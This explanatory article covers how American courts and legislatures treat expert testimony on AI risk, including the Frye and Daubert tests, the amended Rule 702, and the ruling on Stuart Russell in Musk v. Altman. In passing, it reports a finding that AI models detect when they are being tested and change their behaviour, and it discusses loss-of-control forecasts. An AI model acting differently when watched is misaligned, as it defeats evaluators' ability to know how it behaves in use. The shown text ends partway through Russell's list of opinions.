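# How courts and legislatures weigh technical expertise on AI risk

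## What judges and lawmakers do when they hear an expert

Courts and legislatures often have to settle questions that depend on science their members never studied, such as whether a chemical causes cancer, whether a bridge was safe, or whether an artificial intelligence (AI) system could help someone build a weapon. Both listen to experts, people with specialised training or experience. A court does so to decide a dispute between particular parties, under rules that limit what the expert may say, while a legislature is deciding whether to make a law for everyone and has almost no such rules. Experts on AI risk now appear before both, and a statement that is useless to a court can still be decisive for a legislative committee.

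### Who decides what in a trial

In many American trials, a judge and a jury of ordinary citizens divide the work. The judge decides questions of law, including which evidence the jury may hear. The jury decides the facts (who did what, who is telling the truth, whether a product caused an injury) and applies the law to them as the judge explains it. Some civil cases carry no right to a jury, and in those the judge does both jobs.

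Under the U.S. Code's *Rule 39*, a rule of civil procedure, a federal judge in that position may still try any issue with an advisory jury, whose verdict does not bind the court. Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, and its chief executive Sam Altman went to trial this way in spring 2026. According to AP's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026), nine jurors deliberated for two hours and found that Musk had sued too late, and Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers adopted their verdict as the court's own. Michigan Public (2026) reported that she said, "I've always said I would accept the jury's verdict," and that she saw substantial evidence for it.

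### Fact witnesses and expert witnesses

Most people who testify in a trial are fact witnesses, or lay witnesses, who report what they saw, heard or did. The U.S. Code's *Rule 602. Need for Personal Knowledge* limits their testimony to matters they know at first hand. They may offer an everyday opinion, such as that a driver seemed drunk, but not one that takes specialised knowledge. Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley, former members of the OpenAI board that fired Altman in 2023, were fact witnesses at Musk's trial and told the jurors about that decision.

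Expert witnesses do not need first-hand knowledge of the events they testify about. Under Rule 702 of the *Federal Rules of Evidence* (House Judiciary Committee, 2025), a person can qualify as an expert through knowledge, skill, experience, training or education, and may then give opinions. Rule 703 also allows an expert to rely on material that the jury could not otherwise hear, such as other people's studies, if experts in the field would reasonably rely on it.

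The computer scientist Stuart Russell was the only expert on AI technology itself whom Musk's lawyers called in the trial against OpenAI. According to eWeek's *Stuart Russell's 'Tension' Warning Shows the Gap in Musk's OpenAI Case*, his testimony gave jurors a way to think about the race to build more powerful AI but did not on its own show that OpenAI had broken any founding commitment. Expert evidence is normally limited in this way, because an expert on a technology can explain what it does and what might go wrong with it, but someone else usually has to prove what the defendant did.

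The same person can be both a fact witness and an expert witness. An engineer at an AI company might report what she saw a model do during a test, which is fact testimony, and then give her opinion of why the model did it, which is expert testimony. The commentary to the Ninth Circuit's *2.14 [Expert] Opinion Testimony*, a model jury instruction from the federal appeals court for California and other western states, advises judges to make the difference clear to the jury.

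Each side normally picks and pays its own experts, which is why the experts often disagree. Rule 706 lets a judge appoint a neutral expert, though the parties may still call their own.

### Admissibility and weight

Admissibility is whether a court lets evidence be heard at all. Weight is how much the judge or jury believes the evidence once it is admitted. The judge alone decides admissibility, but in a jury trial the jurors decide weight.

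Courts normally admit relevant evidence, meaning evidence that makes a fact that matters to the case even slightly more or less probable. Under Rule 403, a judge may exclude it if the danger of unfair prejudice, confusion or wasted time substantially outweighs its value as proof. The side that calls an expert must also show that, more likely than not, the testimony will help the jury, rests on sufficient facts or data, comes from reliable methods and applies those methods reliably to the case. The judge must check that the testimony meets these requirements, a duty lawyers call gatekeeping. Federal judges do this under the Daubert test, while some state judges still use the older Frye test.

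The National Academies' *The Admissibility of Expert Testimony* (2025), a chapter of the reference manual on science that federal judges use, gives two examples that distinguish an expert who lacks a sufficient basis for an opinion from one whose knowledge merely has gaps. In *Stephens v. Union Pacific Railroad* (2019), a man with mesothelioma, a cancer linked to asbestos, blamed fibres that his father had brought home on his work clothes. Two experts agreed with him, but neither had any information about how much asbestos the father was exposed to at work, or how much, if any, had reached the son. The Ninth Circuit held that the experts lacked a sufficient basis for their opinion, and the railroad won without a trial. The second example, from the committee that revised Rule 702 in 2023, is an expert who has a sufficient basis but has not read every study in existence. That gap affects only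 the weight of the testimony, so the jury hears the expert and the opposing lawyer can ask about the unread studies.

Judges sometimes exclude expert testimony they should have admitted. In *Elosu v. Middlefork Ranch* (2022), a fire investigator concluded that a pilot light had ignited vapours from an oil stain on a wooden deck and burned down a cabin. The trial judge excluded the testimony as speculative and at odds with eyewitness accounts. The Ninth Circuit reversed because weighing the evidence was the jury's job. In any contested science, a judge may exclude an expert who cannot explain how she reached her conclusion, but not merely because the judge finds that conclusion hard to believe.

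Jurors have wide freedom in weighing expert testimony. Under the Ninth Circuit instruction, they may accept or reject an expert's opinion, and should consider the witness's background, the reasons given and all the other evidence. The instruction avoids the word "expert" because jurors might take it as the judge's endorsement. California jurors may reject even uncontradicted expert testimony, as long as they do not do so arbitrarily, according to the case law in Justia's *CACI No. 219. Expert Witness Testimony*. When experts disagree, the state's instruction, in Forms Workflow's *Conflicting Expert Testimony*, directs jurors to compare the experts' reasons and the facts behind them, and allows them to compare qualifications. It does not mention how many other scientists hold each view. A juror who hears one expert per side could easily conclude that a field is evenly split when it is not.

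### More likely than not

In a civil case the plaintiff, the party who sues, usually has to prove the claim by a "preponderance of the evidence". Under the Ninth Circuit's *1.6 Burden of Proof*, jurors must find the claim "more probably true than not true". If *p* is the probability that the claim is true given all the evidence, the plaintiff wins when *p* is greater than 0.5 and loses otherwise, including in a tie. One federal judge, in instructions published by Justia, told jurors they had to conclude that a party had failed to prove something if they could not decide whether it was more likely true than not.

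Some scholars of evidence object to defining the plaintiff's burden of proof as a probability above one half. Suppose a claim has two independent parts, each with a probability of 0.7. The chance that both are true is 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49, so the claim should fail, yet jurors who considered each part separately would find both proved. Some scholars avoid this problem by saying that jurors compare how strongly they believe an allegation with how strongly they disbelieve it, without calculating probabilities. For most purposes, "above one half" is still a fair shorthand for the plaintiff's burden.

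The threshold is the same whatever is at stake. A plaintiff who lost a thousand dollars recovers all of it if her claim is 51 percent likely to be true and nothing if it is 49 percent likely, and the same would hold if she had lost a billion. This is a reasonable way to settle disputes about the past, where a claim is either true or false and one side has to win, but it works much less well for dangers. Suppose every expert agrees that a product has a 5 percent chance of killing a million people. The average toll is 50,000 deaths (0.05 × 1,000,000), but the claim that the product will kill a million people falls far short of the threshold. A plaintiff could perhaps prove instead that the product carries a 5 percent chance of killing a million people, but that would help her only if the law she sues under treats such a chance as enough.

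### What a legislature can do instead

The Federal Rules of Evidence apply to proceedings in United States courts, not to congressional committee hearings. No one has to show that a committee witness uses reliable methods, and no judge is there to exclude a witness who doesn't. Any screening happens earlier, when the committee's members and staff choose whom to invite. Each member is then free to decide how much weight to give the testimony.

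A judge with a live case must eventually rule for one side, but lawmakers who hear two scientists contradict each other can do nothing, pay for more research, or pass a law that makes sense whichever scientist is right. They can also act on a risk that no plaintiff could prove. If a precaution costs *C* and prevents a harm that has probability *p* and would cost *L*, it is worth taking on average whenever *p* × *L* is greater than *C*. The probability only has to exceed *C*/*L*, which can be far below one half when the precaution is cheap and the loss is enormous. The 5 percent probability that defeats the plaintiff can therefore easily justify a safety law.

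Lawmakers seldom reason this neatly, and no rule of evidence stops them from ignoring strong evidence or acting on weak evidence.

Courts do some of their own work in this looser way. The advisory committee's note to the U.S. Code's *Rule 201* separates adjudicative facts, which concern the parties to a case (who did what, when, and with what intent), from legislative facts, which are general facts about the world on which a law or legal rule rests. The legal scholar Kenneth Davis coined the terms in 1942. The note's example is *Hawkins v. United States* (1958), in which the Supreme Court kept an old rule that stopped one spouse from testifying against the other in a criminal trial. The justices wrote that such testimony "would, we think, be likely to destroy almost any marriage". That is a claim about marriages in general, and the committee thought it hardly indisputable.

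Judges may nonetheless rely on claims of this kind. When they decide what the law should be, they can do their own reading, accept or reject what either side offers, and make no formal finding. So a scientist's general views about AI may influence a judge through a written brief without passing the screening the scientist would face as a witness.

### What AI risk experts are asked about

Bengio, Clare and Prunkl (2026) and more than 100 other contributors prepared the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which reviews the risks of general-purpose AI, the kind that can do many different tasks. Twenty-nine countries, the United Nations, the European Union and the OECD, a club of mostly rich countries, each nominated a representative to its advisory panel. The report groups the risks into three categories, which IISD's *Expert Report Identifies AI Risks, Recommends Solutions* summarises.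 Misuse means people using AI to do harm, through crime, cyberattacks, or biological and chemical weapons. Malfunctions are failures of the system itself, such as misleading answers. Systemic risks are effects on society as a whole, including lost jobs and weakened human autonomy.

In that scheme, loss of control is a type of malfunction. It means AI systems acting outside their operators' direction in ways the operators cannot readily stop. Grouping it with a chatbot's wrong answer is rather odd, since the worst versions involve systems more capable than any that exist.

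For a court, the topic of an expert's claim matters less than the kind of evidence that can exist for it. Some claims are about systems that researchers have tested. For example, AAP's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks* (2026) summarises the 2026 review's finding that models can tell when they are being tested and change their behaviour. An opposing expert with access to the same model can repeat the experiment, and a judge can ask how often the method gives a wrong result. Judges know what a good answer looks like. When a federal appeals court approved STRmix, a program that interprets mixed DNA samples, it could point to more than 50 peer-reviewed articles and to trials on laboratory-mixed samples, in which the program correctly excluded non-contributors 99.1 percent of the time. But if an AI model behaves differently when it detects a test, an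 expert can prove what it did in the laboratory more easily than what it will do for customers.

Other claims concern past incidents. CADE's *Second International AI Safety Report 2026 warns of expanding capabilities* (2026) lists scams, fraud, blackmail and fake intimate images among the misuses in the review. Suppose a woman loses her savings to a caller who used AI to imitate her son's voice, and she sues the company whose software she blames. She can testify about the call and bring bank records and perhaps a recording. The experts may argue bitterly over whether the company's software produced the voice, but that question has an answer, and evidence can raise the probability that it did above one half.

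Forecasts about systems that nobody has built are the hardest for a court to weigh. One example is the prospect, which Musk himself raised, that superhuman AI might one day kill everyone. SecurityWeek reported that during the trial the judge warned the lawyers not to get "sidetracked" by AI's dangers. No laboratory can test a system that doesn't exist, so the forecast has no error rate like STRmix's. The expert has to reason forward from today's models, and a judge may find too large a jump between the evidence and the conclusion. In *General Electric v. Joiner* (1997), the Supreme Court called such a jump an "analytical gap". The experts in that case blamed a man's lung cancer on industrial chemicals known as PCBs, partly because infant mice exposed to PCBs had developed cancer, though of a different kind. A lawyer opposing an AI forecast will similarly argue that today's chatbots are too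 different from the predicted system to support the expert's conclusion.

The standard of proof adds to the difficulty, because a scientist who puts the chance of catastrophe at 10 percent might alarm a legislator but has also conceded that the catastrophe will probably not happen. Even the pace of progress is uncertain. *International AI safety report 2026* (2026), from Australia's Department of Industry, describes the 2026 review as allowing that AI progress could slow or plateau before 2030.

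Courts accept some forecasts. A jury that compensates an injured worker for lost future wages relies on one, usually from an economist. Anyone can check the economist's method against decades of wage and mortality tables drawn from people much like the plaintiff, but nobody has a comparable record for AI systems that do not yet exist.

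## Two tests for admitting scientific testimony: general acceptance and reliability

Long before anyone sued over AI, judges had to decide whether to admit testimony based on unproven science. American courts have mostly used two tests. A judge applying the Frye test asks whether scientists in the relevant field generally accept the expert's method. A judge applying the Daubert test, which all federal courts use, asks whether the method is reliable and treats general acceptance as one of several signs of reliability.

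### Frye and the blood-pressure test

In the early 1920s, James Alphonso Frye stood trial for murder in Washington, D.C. He had confessed and then retracted his confession. His lawyers wanted the jury to hear from William Moulton Marston, a psychologist who had invented a lie detector based on systolic blood pressure. Marston had tested Frye and believed him. *Frye's Backstory* (2014), an article in a journal of psychiatry and law, treats the episode as a case of "scientific hubris". The trial judge excluded the evidence, and Frye appealed.

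One sentence in the D.C. Circuit's very short opinion in *Frye v. United States* (1923) shaped American trials for seventy years. The judges wrote that courts would go a long way in admitting testimony that an expert deduces from a well-recognised principle, but that the thing from which the expert makes the deduction must have "gained general acceptance in the particular field in which it belongs". They took the field to be physiology and psychology, found that Marston's test had not yet gained acceptance there, and upheld Frye's conviction.

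A judge using this rule has to identify the expert's method, decide which field it belongs to, and find out whether people in that field accept it. The judge then checks that the witness is qualified, as LSU Law's *The Frye Rule* explains. The rule's main attraction is that the judge doesn't have to understand the science.

The result of the general acceptance test depends heavily on which field the court chooses. Handwriting examiners will almost certainly accept handwriting comparison, but statisticians might not. The test also excludes sound methods that are too new for most scientists to have an opinion on, and admits bad ones that a whole profession believes in. The Supreme Court later observed that general acceptance does not help show that testimony is reliable when the discipline itself is unreliable, and gave astrology and necromancy as examples.

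### Daubert and its five factors

Congress enacted the Federal Rules of Evidence in 1975, and the original Rule 702 did not mention general acceptance. Courts disagreed for nearly two decades about whether *Frye* had survived, until *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals* (1993) settled the question. The plaintiffs in *Daubert* blamed their birth defects on Bendectin, an anti-nausea drug their mothers had taken during pregnancy. Their experts relied on animal studies, the drug's chemical structure, and a reanalysis of existing epidemiological studies (studies of disease in human populations). The trial judge excluded their testimony because scientists did not generally accept these methods as proof that a drug causes birth defects.

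The Supreme Court unanimously rejected general acceptance as the only test. Trial judges must now find that scientific testimony is relevant and more likely than not reliable before admitting it, and the Court suggested five factors for them to consider. The National Academies' *Reference Manual on Scientific Evidence* (2025) illustrates these factors with *United States v. Gissantaner* (2021), which concerned the DNA program STRmix. Police had found a gun in a drawer belonging to the defendant's roommate. The program calculated that the DNA on the handle was 49 million times more likely if the defendant had contributed to it than if he had not. The trial judge excluded that result, but the appeals court applied the factors and reversed.

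*Testing.* The judge asks whether anyone has tested or could test the theory or technique. The Court drew on the idea that a scientific hypothesis must be falsifiable, meaning that some possible observation would show it to be wrong. The trials of STRmix on laboratory-mixed samples, for example, could have shown that the program was wrong.

*Peer review and publication.* Other scientists who read a paper closely may spot its flaws. The justices did not require publication, since a good new idea may not have reached a journal yet. In the STRmix case, the court also considered who had done the checking, and noted that people unconnected with the program's developers had carried out two of three studies.

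The judge asks about the technique's error rate, or how often it gives a wrong answer. This is hard to answer because a technique can be wrong in more than one way. Suppose a lie detector catches 90 percent of liars and wrongly accuses 10 percent of truthful people. If 10 out of 100 people are lying, it will accuse 9 liars and 9 truthful people, so half of its accusations are false even though it is "90 percent accurate". A judge who hears a single figure should ask which mistake it counts and in what group of people.

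*Standards and controls.* Written procedures stop two operators from getting different results from the same sample. A national association of forensic laboratories had written such procedures for programs like STRmix.

*General acceptance.* The Frye test survives here as one consideration. The FBI and many government laboratories use STRmix, which helped.

No factor is decisive and the list is open-ended. Chief Justice Rehnquist disagreed with this part of the decision and objected that it would require judges to become "amateur scientists". The Court told judges to exclude unreliable testimony, but added that cross-examination and contrary evidence were the usual way to attack evidence that is "shaky but admissible". For thirty years, some judges treated "shaky" as a reason to admit almost any testimony.

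### Research done for a lawsuit

The Bendectin plaintiffs won at the Supreme Court, but they lost when the case returned to the Ninth Circuit, which applied the new test in 1995 and excluded their experts again. The court also considered whether an expert's opinion grew out of research done independently of the lawsuit, as judges have done ever since. A scientist's normal workplace, the court wrote, "is the lab or the field, not the courtroom or the lawyer's office". Independent research has to attract funding and survive colleagues' criticism, and the researcher doesn't know which party it will help.

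An expert who did the work for the lawsuit may still testify, but she must explain exactly how she reached her conclusion and point to an objective source, such as a journal article or a professional body's policy statement, showing that at least "a recognized minority of scientists" in her field work that way. The Bendectin experts could not meet this requirement. They had published nothing on whether the drug causes birth defects, and other scientists had not thought their work worth a comment.

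Whether an expert's research was independent of litigation should matter less in some cases. An expert can investigate why a particular person fell ill only after it happens, and by then a lawsuit is often expected. Some disciplines exist largely to serve the courts, so it would be odd to hold litigation work against their practitioners. In 2017, the Ninth Circuit ruled that a judge had put too much weight on the lack of independent, published research on a disease so rare that hardly anyone would publish on it.

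### Joiner, Kumho and the expert's own say-so

In the PCB case, *General Electric v. Joiner* (1997), the Supreme Court settled how far appeals courts should defer to a trial judge's ruling on expert testimony. The appeals court had reviewed the ruling especially strictly because the judge had excluded the testimony. The justices held that appeals courts must apply the same lenient standard, "abuse of discretion", whether the judge admits or excludes the expert. Two reasonable judges can therefore reach opposite conclusions about the same expert, and both rulings may survive an appeal.

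The justices then looked at the four human studies the experts relied on. Two had found no statistically significant link between PCBs and cancer, one did not mention PCBs, and the fourth had found a link, but among workers who were also exposed to other carcinogens. In the Court's view, the experts' conclusion rested on their own say-so, or *ipse dixit* (Latin for "he himself said it").

Justice Stevens objected that the majority had rejected the studies one at a time, although scientists often weigh all the evidence together. His point holds in principle. Suppose the odds that a chemical causes a disease start at 1 to 4, and each of four independent studies gives a result that is twice as likely if the chemical causes the disease as if it doesn't. One study alone raises the odds only to 1 to 2. All four together multiply them by 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 16, to 4 to 1, or an 80 percent probability.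 The arithmetic fails if the studies share a flaw or if, as the majority complained, some of them are not evidence at all. The disagreement matters for AI risk because researchers in that field tend to argue from many partial lines of evidence and seldom from a single decisive experiment.

*Kumho Tire v. Carmichael* (1999) extended the judge's duty to experts who are not scientists. After a tyre failed, an expert who had once worked for Michelin blamed a defect. He used his own four-part test to rule out underinflation and similar causes. No other tyre expert used the test, and he discounted some results that pointed to underinflation. The Court upheld his exclusion. It said an expert must show in court "the same level of intellectual rigor" as in ordinary professional work, and the justices doubted that he would have given such a report to Michelin.

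The reliability test does not require every expert to give an error rate for their methods. If the witness is a perfume tester who can distinguish 140 odours at a sniff, a judge might ask only whether others in the trade would accept his methods. Experience can be enough if the witness explains how it leads to the conclusion.

### Rule 702 since December 2023

The rule-makers wrote these decisions into Rule 702 in 2000 and amended the rule again effective December 1, 2023. The U.S. Code's *Rule 702* (2023) requires the side offering a qualified expert to convince the judge that the opinion "more likely than not" meets four conditions: (a) it will help the jury, or the judge if there is no jury; (b) it rests on "sufficient facts or data"; (c) it comes from "reliable principles and methods"; and (d) it "reflects a reliable application" of them to the case.

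The 2023 amendment made two changes. First, it wrote into the rule that the side offering an expert must show it is "more likely than not" that the testimony meets the rule's requirements. This was already the law, but the advisory committee that drafts the rules had found that "many courts" were leaving juries to decide whether an expert had enough facts or had applied the method properly, and it called those rulings incorrect. Second, the amendment reworded part (d), which had required that the expert "has reliably applied" the methods. The judge now looks at the opinion itself and at whether it goes further than the method allows.

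The second change grew out of worries about forensic experts who had claimed more certainty in criminal trials than their methods justified. Capra (2024), a law professor who worked with the committee, recalls that the scientist Eric Lander, whose presidential advisory council was reviewing forensic testimony, asked for an official note setting standards for it. The committee could issue a note only with an actual amendment, but the council's report persuaded Capra that something had to be done. In its note, the committee now advises forensic experts not to claim absolute certainty when their method is subjective, and urges judges to get an estimate of the method's error rate where they can.

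The amendment requires a party to show that its expert's opinion is reliable, but the opinion does not have to be perfect. Reliability is easier to show than correctness, and two experts who contradict each other can both meet this standard.

### How appeals courts apply the amended rule

Peter Engilis sprayed the weedkiller Roundup around his Florida homes several times a month for 25 years and developed a blood cancer. His expert witness, the oncologist Andrew Schneider, used a standard technique called differential etiology, in which a doctor lists every plausible cause of a patient's illness and rules them out until the most likely one remains. Schneider ruled out obesity because a fact sheet prepared for the lawsuit listed Engilis as "negative" for it. At a hearing, lawyers for Monsanto, Roundup's manufacturer, showed him medical records that put Engilis's body mass index at about 33,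 above the usual obesity threshold of 30. Schneider conceded that he couldn't say whether Engilis was obese.

He then argued that, in any case, obesity does not cause this kind of cancer. In 34 years of practice he had seen both fat and skinny people get it. He also mentioned an article he had found on Google the night before, in which only three of forty studies showed a link.

In *Engilis v. Monsanto Company* (2025), the Ninth Circuit upheld the exclusion of Schneider's testimony, and Engilis, who had no other evidence that Roundup caused his cancer, lost without a trial. Schneider may well have been right about obesity, but the judges considered only whether his written report gave a sound basis for ruling it out. The report contained no studies on the question and no account of his clinical experience. The judges also held that there is "no presumption in favor of admission". This was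 notable because the trial judge in the Roundup litigation had once remarked that the Ninth Circuit seemed "more tolerant of shaky expert opinions" than other circuits, a line quoted in Faegre Drinker's *Clearing the Weeds*. The panel applied the old wording because the trial judge had ruled two weeks before the amendment took effect, but it added that the new wording would have led to the same result.

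Six days later another appeals court reached the opposite result. Lee Ann Sommerville claimed that a chemical plant in West Virginia had exposed her to ethylene oxide, a gas that causes cancer. Her expert, Ranajit Sahu, estimated the exposure with a computer program that models how pollution spreads. Nobody challenged the program, but the trial judge objected to Sahu's inputs. Sahu had used wind measurements from 1985 and 1986 for all of 1984 to 2019, and emissions figures for 1984 that the company had described as "drastically overstated" when it reported them.

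In *Sommerville v. Union Carbide Corporation* (2025), a Fourth Circuit panel voted 2–1 to reverse the exclusion of Sahu's expert testimony. Sahu had explained his choices (for instance, the plant had no wind data for other years), and the majority held that doubts about an expert's factual basis affect the weight of the testimony, not its admissibility. The dissenting judge thought this gave a "get-out-of-Daubert-free card" to anyone who puts bad data into a good model.

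Union Carbide and Covestro's *Petition for a Writ of Certiorari* (2026) asked the Supreme Court to review the case, arguing that the First and Fourth Circuits always leave an expert's factual basis to the jury, while five other circuits require the judge to examine it first. That overstates the split somewhat, because the Fourth Circuit majority accepted that a judge may exclude an opinion that lacks sufficient support in the record. But the majority relied on an older decision that, according to the petition, the head of the drafting subcommittee had singled out as an example of the error. On May 26, 2026, the Supreme Court declined to hear the case (U.S. Chamber of Commerce, *Sommerville v. Union Carbide Corp*), so the disagreement among the circuits remains.

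Courts that have changed how they screen expert testimony have mostly become stricter. The Washington Legal Foundation (2025), which favours stricter screening, found that several circuits are now willing to exclude opinions that their older precedents would have let in. In May 2025 the full Federal Circuit, which hears patent appeals, ordered a new trial on damages in *EcoFactor v. Google* because the trial judge had admitted unsupported testimony about royalty rates, according to White & Case's *Federal Circuit tightens standard for patent damages experts*.

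The same court has also found a trial judge too strict. In *Barry v. DePuy Synthes*, a dispute over spinal surgery patents, the judge excluded two experts in the middle of the trial. One had run a survey, and IP Update's *Barry v. DePuy Synthes Companies, et al* reports that the judge faulted how he had chosen respondents and worded the questions. The Federal Circuit reversed in January 2026 because, according to National Law Review's *Expert Had Firm Grip on Rule 702* (2026), the judge had confused admissibility with credibility and weight. The decision is relevant to anyone who hopes to use a survey of AI researchers in court.

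### The states, and California's two rules

State courts make their own rules of evidence. Most now use some version of the reliability test, including Texas and, since 2019, Florida. New York, Illinois, Pennsylvania and Washington still apply the general acceptance test when an expert relies on a novel scientific method.

California, where many AI companies have their headquarters and are often sued, has two rules. The first applies to new scientific techniques and comes from *People v. Kelly* (1976), a case about identifying a speaker from a "voiceprint". The party offering the evidence must show that the relevant scientists generally accept the technique, that the witness is a qualified expert on it, and that whoever used it followed the correct procedures. California's supreme court kept this rule after *Daubert*.

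The second, from *Sargon Enterprises v. University of Southern California* (2012), applies to expert opinion generally. The judge must exclude an opinion if it rests on material that experts could not reasonably rely on, if that material does not support the expert's reasons, or if the opinion is speculative. The judge may not choose between two competing opinions that both pass. Sargon, a small dental implant company that had made about $100,000 in 1998, accused the university of botching a clinical trial. Its expert predicted that the company would otherwise have grown to rival the world's leading implant makers, and he estimated the lost profits at between about $200 million and more than $1 billion. The court upheld the exclusion of his forecast as speculative.

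Neither California rule applies in the state's federal courts. Engilis sued under Florida law in a federal court in Florida, and the federal judge in San Francisco who later took over the case still used Rule 702. An AI company and its opponent may therefore care a good deal about whether a state or federal court in the same city hears their case.

### Do judges make good gatekeepers?

The Daubert test depends on judges being able to tell good science from bad. In a survey published in 2001, Sophia Gatowski and colleagues interviewed 400 state trial judges, chosen at random in proportion to the number of judges in each state. About nine in ten supported the gatekeeping role. The researchers also asked the judges how they would use each Daubert factor and scored their answers. Most judges understood peer review and general acceptance well enough, but only about 6 percent clearly understood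 falsifiability, and only about 4 percent clearly understood error rates. They were weakest on the factors that Daubert had added to Frye and that require a judge to think about the science directly.

In an experiment published in 2000, Margaret Kovera and Bradley McAuliff sent Florida judges a description of a sexual harassment case in which an expert wanted to testify about her own study. Some judges read about a well-designed study, and others read about one that lacked a control group or had some other basic flaw. The researchers also varied whether a journal had peer-reviewed and published the study. Of the 144 judges who replied, only about 17 percent would have admitted the testimony, and they were no more likely to admit the good study than the flawed ones. Peer review made no difference either. Judges with some scientific training did a little better. At a real hearing, an opposing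 lawyer would presumably have pointed out the missing control group, but that would help only if the judge could understand why it mattered.

In 2005 Edward Cheng and Albert Yoon studied whether the choice of test changes anything. A defendant sued in state court by someone from another state can often move the case to federal court, where Daubert applies. If defendants' lawyers think Daubert is stricter on plaintiffs' experts, they should move cases more often from states that use Frye. New York used Frye throughout the period, while neighbouring Connecticut switched to a version of Daubert in 1997, which should have given defendants there less reason to move their cases. Cheng and Yoon found no sign of this effect in the two states or in national data. However, lawyers' choices are only indirect evidence of what judges do. In 2012 Eric Helland and Jonathan Klick looked instead at the experts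 who appeared in state cases and also found little change when a state adopted Daubert.

On the other hand, Lloyd Dixon and Brian Gill of the research organisation RAND read 399 federal rulings from 1980 to 1999 and found that judges examined reliability more closely after Daubert and, for several years, excluded more of the challenged evidence. These findings can all be true if Daubert, decided in 1993, made judges everywhere more suspicious of experts, whichever test their state used. A judge's own grasp of science probably matters more than which test applies, though most of this evidence is more than twenty years old.

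### Whom a strict gate helps

Supporters of gatekeeping argue that jurors often lack the background to see when an expert has gone beyond her data, and that they may defer to an impressive witness. A judge can take a day to hear the challenge, read the studies and write reasons that an appeals court can check, whereas a jury gives no reasons. A firm rule also discourages lawyers from looking for an expert who will say whatever helps their case.

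The usual objection to these tests is that they favour defendants. They formally apply equally to both sides, but the plaintiff has the burden of proof. Excluding a plaintiff's only expert on causation ends the case, as happened to Engilis, while a defendant who loses an expert can still go to trial and argue that the plaintiff hasn't proved the claim. Michael Risinger, a law professor who reviewed the reported decisions in 2000, found that civil defendants won most of their challenges to plaintiffs' experts. Criminal defendants, who ought to benefit from the same rule, almost always lost their challenges to prosecution experts. Industry groups have campaigned for stricter tests.

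Defenders have fair answers to the claim that the rule is biased as written. They reply that a plaintiff who cannot produce one reliable expert should lose, and that a company should not have to pay for an illness it did not cause. They can add that defendants' success in most challenges proves little, because they may challenge only the weakest experts. The committee that wrote the 2000 amendment described exclusion as "the exception rather than the rule".

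The case for excluding an expert who relies on thin data is weaker when the defendant controls the data. Sahu used two years of wind measurements because the plant's owners had supplied no others. A judge who excludes an expert in that position may reward the defendant for limiting the records. Plaintiffs suing AI companies will often face this problem, because a company decides which tests to run on its models, which logs to keep and how long an old model stays available. The remedy is probably to make companies hand over records before trial, since lowering the standard for experts would also help bad ones.

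### A capability evaluation and a forecast

Suppose an attacker with no technical training uses an AI model to break into a hospital's computers, and the hospital sues the model's developer in federal court. The hospital's expert has run a capability evaluation, a test of what a model can do. She recruited 200 volunteers without security training and asked them to break into a copy of the hospital's network. She randomly assigned 100 of them to use the model, while the other 100 had only a search engine. Forty of the volunteers with the model succeeded, compared with twenty of those without it.

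Her method does well on testing, because the developer's own expert can repeat the experiment as long as the same version of the model still exists. Its margin of error can also be calculated. The difference is 20 percentage points, with a 95 percent confidence interval of roughly 8 to 32 points, and if the model were no help, chance would produce a gap that large only about once in 500 experiments. Scientists in many fields accept randomised trials. Peer review is a weaker point if she ran the study for the lawsuit, though she can meet the Ninth Circuit's 1995 requirement by pointing to published trials with the same design. Her weakest point is standards, because evaluators have no settled rules for how much practice the volunteers should get with the model or how closely the copy must resemble the real network, and different choices could change the result.

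A judge would probably admit this testimony and leave the arguments about practice time to the jury. Part (d) of the rule would still limit the expert's conclusions. She could testify that the model makes untrained people better at this kind of attack, but to say that the attacker would have failed without it, she would need evidence about that attacker.

The developer might answer with its own evaluation, in which the model failed. Although a success shows that a model can do something, a failure may only show that the testers did not ask in the right way. An expert who testifies that a model *cannot* do something therefore needs more evidence than one who testifies that it can.

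Suppose the hospital's expert also wants to tell the jury that there is a 15 percent chance of AI systems escaping human control and causing a catastrophe by 2045. Nobody can check this estimate before 2045, and even then one outcome would not show whether 15 percent was the right number. Forecasters establish an error rate by making many predictions. If someone gives a 15 percent probability to each of 100 events, about 15 of them should happen. The expert may have a good record of predicting elections or AI benchmark results a year ahead, but a judge can't infer from that record how accurate she is about an unprecedented event two decades away.

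The other factors help her a little more. Journals publish papers on AI risk, although a reviewer can check the argument much more easily than the final number. There are careful procedures for collecting experts' probabilities, but two people can follow the same procedure and arrive at 1 percent and 50 percent. No figure has general acceptance. If she published the forecast years before the lawsuit, nobody can say that she invented it for the hospital. That is her best answer, and one the Bendectin experts lacked, but it shows only that she is sincere. It does not close the gap between today's models and her 15 percent, and under *Joiner* a judge could exclude the forecast for that reason alone. The hospital would also have to explain how a catastrophe in 2045 is relevant to its own break-in.

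An expert could get much of the reasoning behind her forecast admitted by leaving out the forecast itself. The committee's 2000 note preserves the old practice of letting an expert teach the jury general principles without applying them to the facts, if the subject fits the case and the testimony is reliable. She might explain how developers train a model, why it can learn behaviour they did not intend, and what current tests fail to detect, all of which other researchers can check. In *Musk v. Altman* the judge admitted three of Stuart Russell's opinions and excluded only the one on catastrophe.

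In a California state court, *Kelly* might not apply to the forecast, because an expert who gives her own judgment isn't using a new scientific technique. The developer's lawyers would instead cite *Sargon* and compare her with the expert in that case, who predicted a billion dollars in profits for a company that had made a hundred thousand.

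## The ruling on Stuart Russell's testimony in Musk v. Altman

Elon Musk, who provided much of OpenAI's early money when it was a nonprofit, sued the company, Sam Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, in 2024. He accused them of betraying OpenAI's charitable mission by turning the organization into a for-profit business. He also sued Microsoft, a major OpenAI investor, alleging that it helped them.

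Musk's lawyers hired Russell, a professor at the University of California, Berkeley and co-author of a standard AI textbook, to explain the technology and its dangers. OpenAI asked Judge Gonzalez Rogers to exclude him under Rules 702 and 403. She heard arguments on March 13, 2026 and ruled on March 25 in *Pretrial Order No. 2* (US District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026). Her discussion of Russell takes up less than two of the order's twelve pages.

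### The three opinions she admitted

Russell summarised his report as four opinions:

1. AI is a powerful and transformative technology.
2. Without investment and further progress in understanding and controlling AI, it presents substantial risks of misuse, systemic effects and malfunction.
3. AI companies and governments have very strong incentives to pursue artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can match or exceed people across a very broad range of tasks, despite the safety risks.
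4. "Were the risks of AI not adequately addressed, they could become potentially catastrophic."

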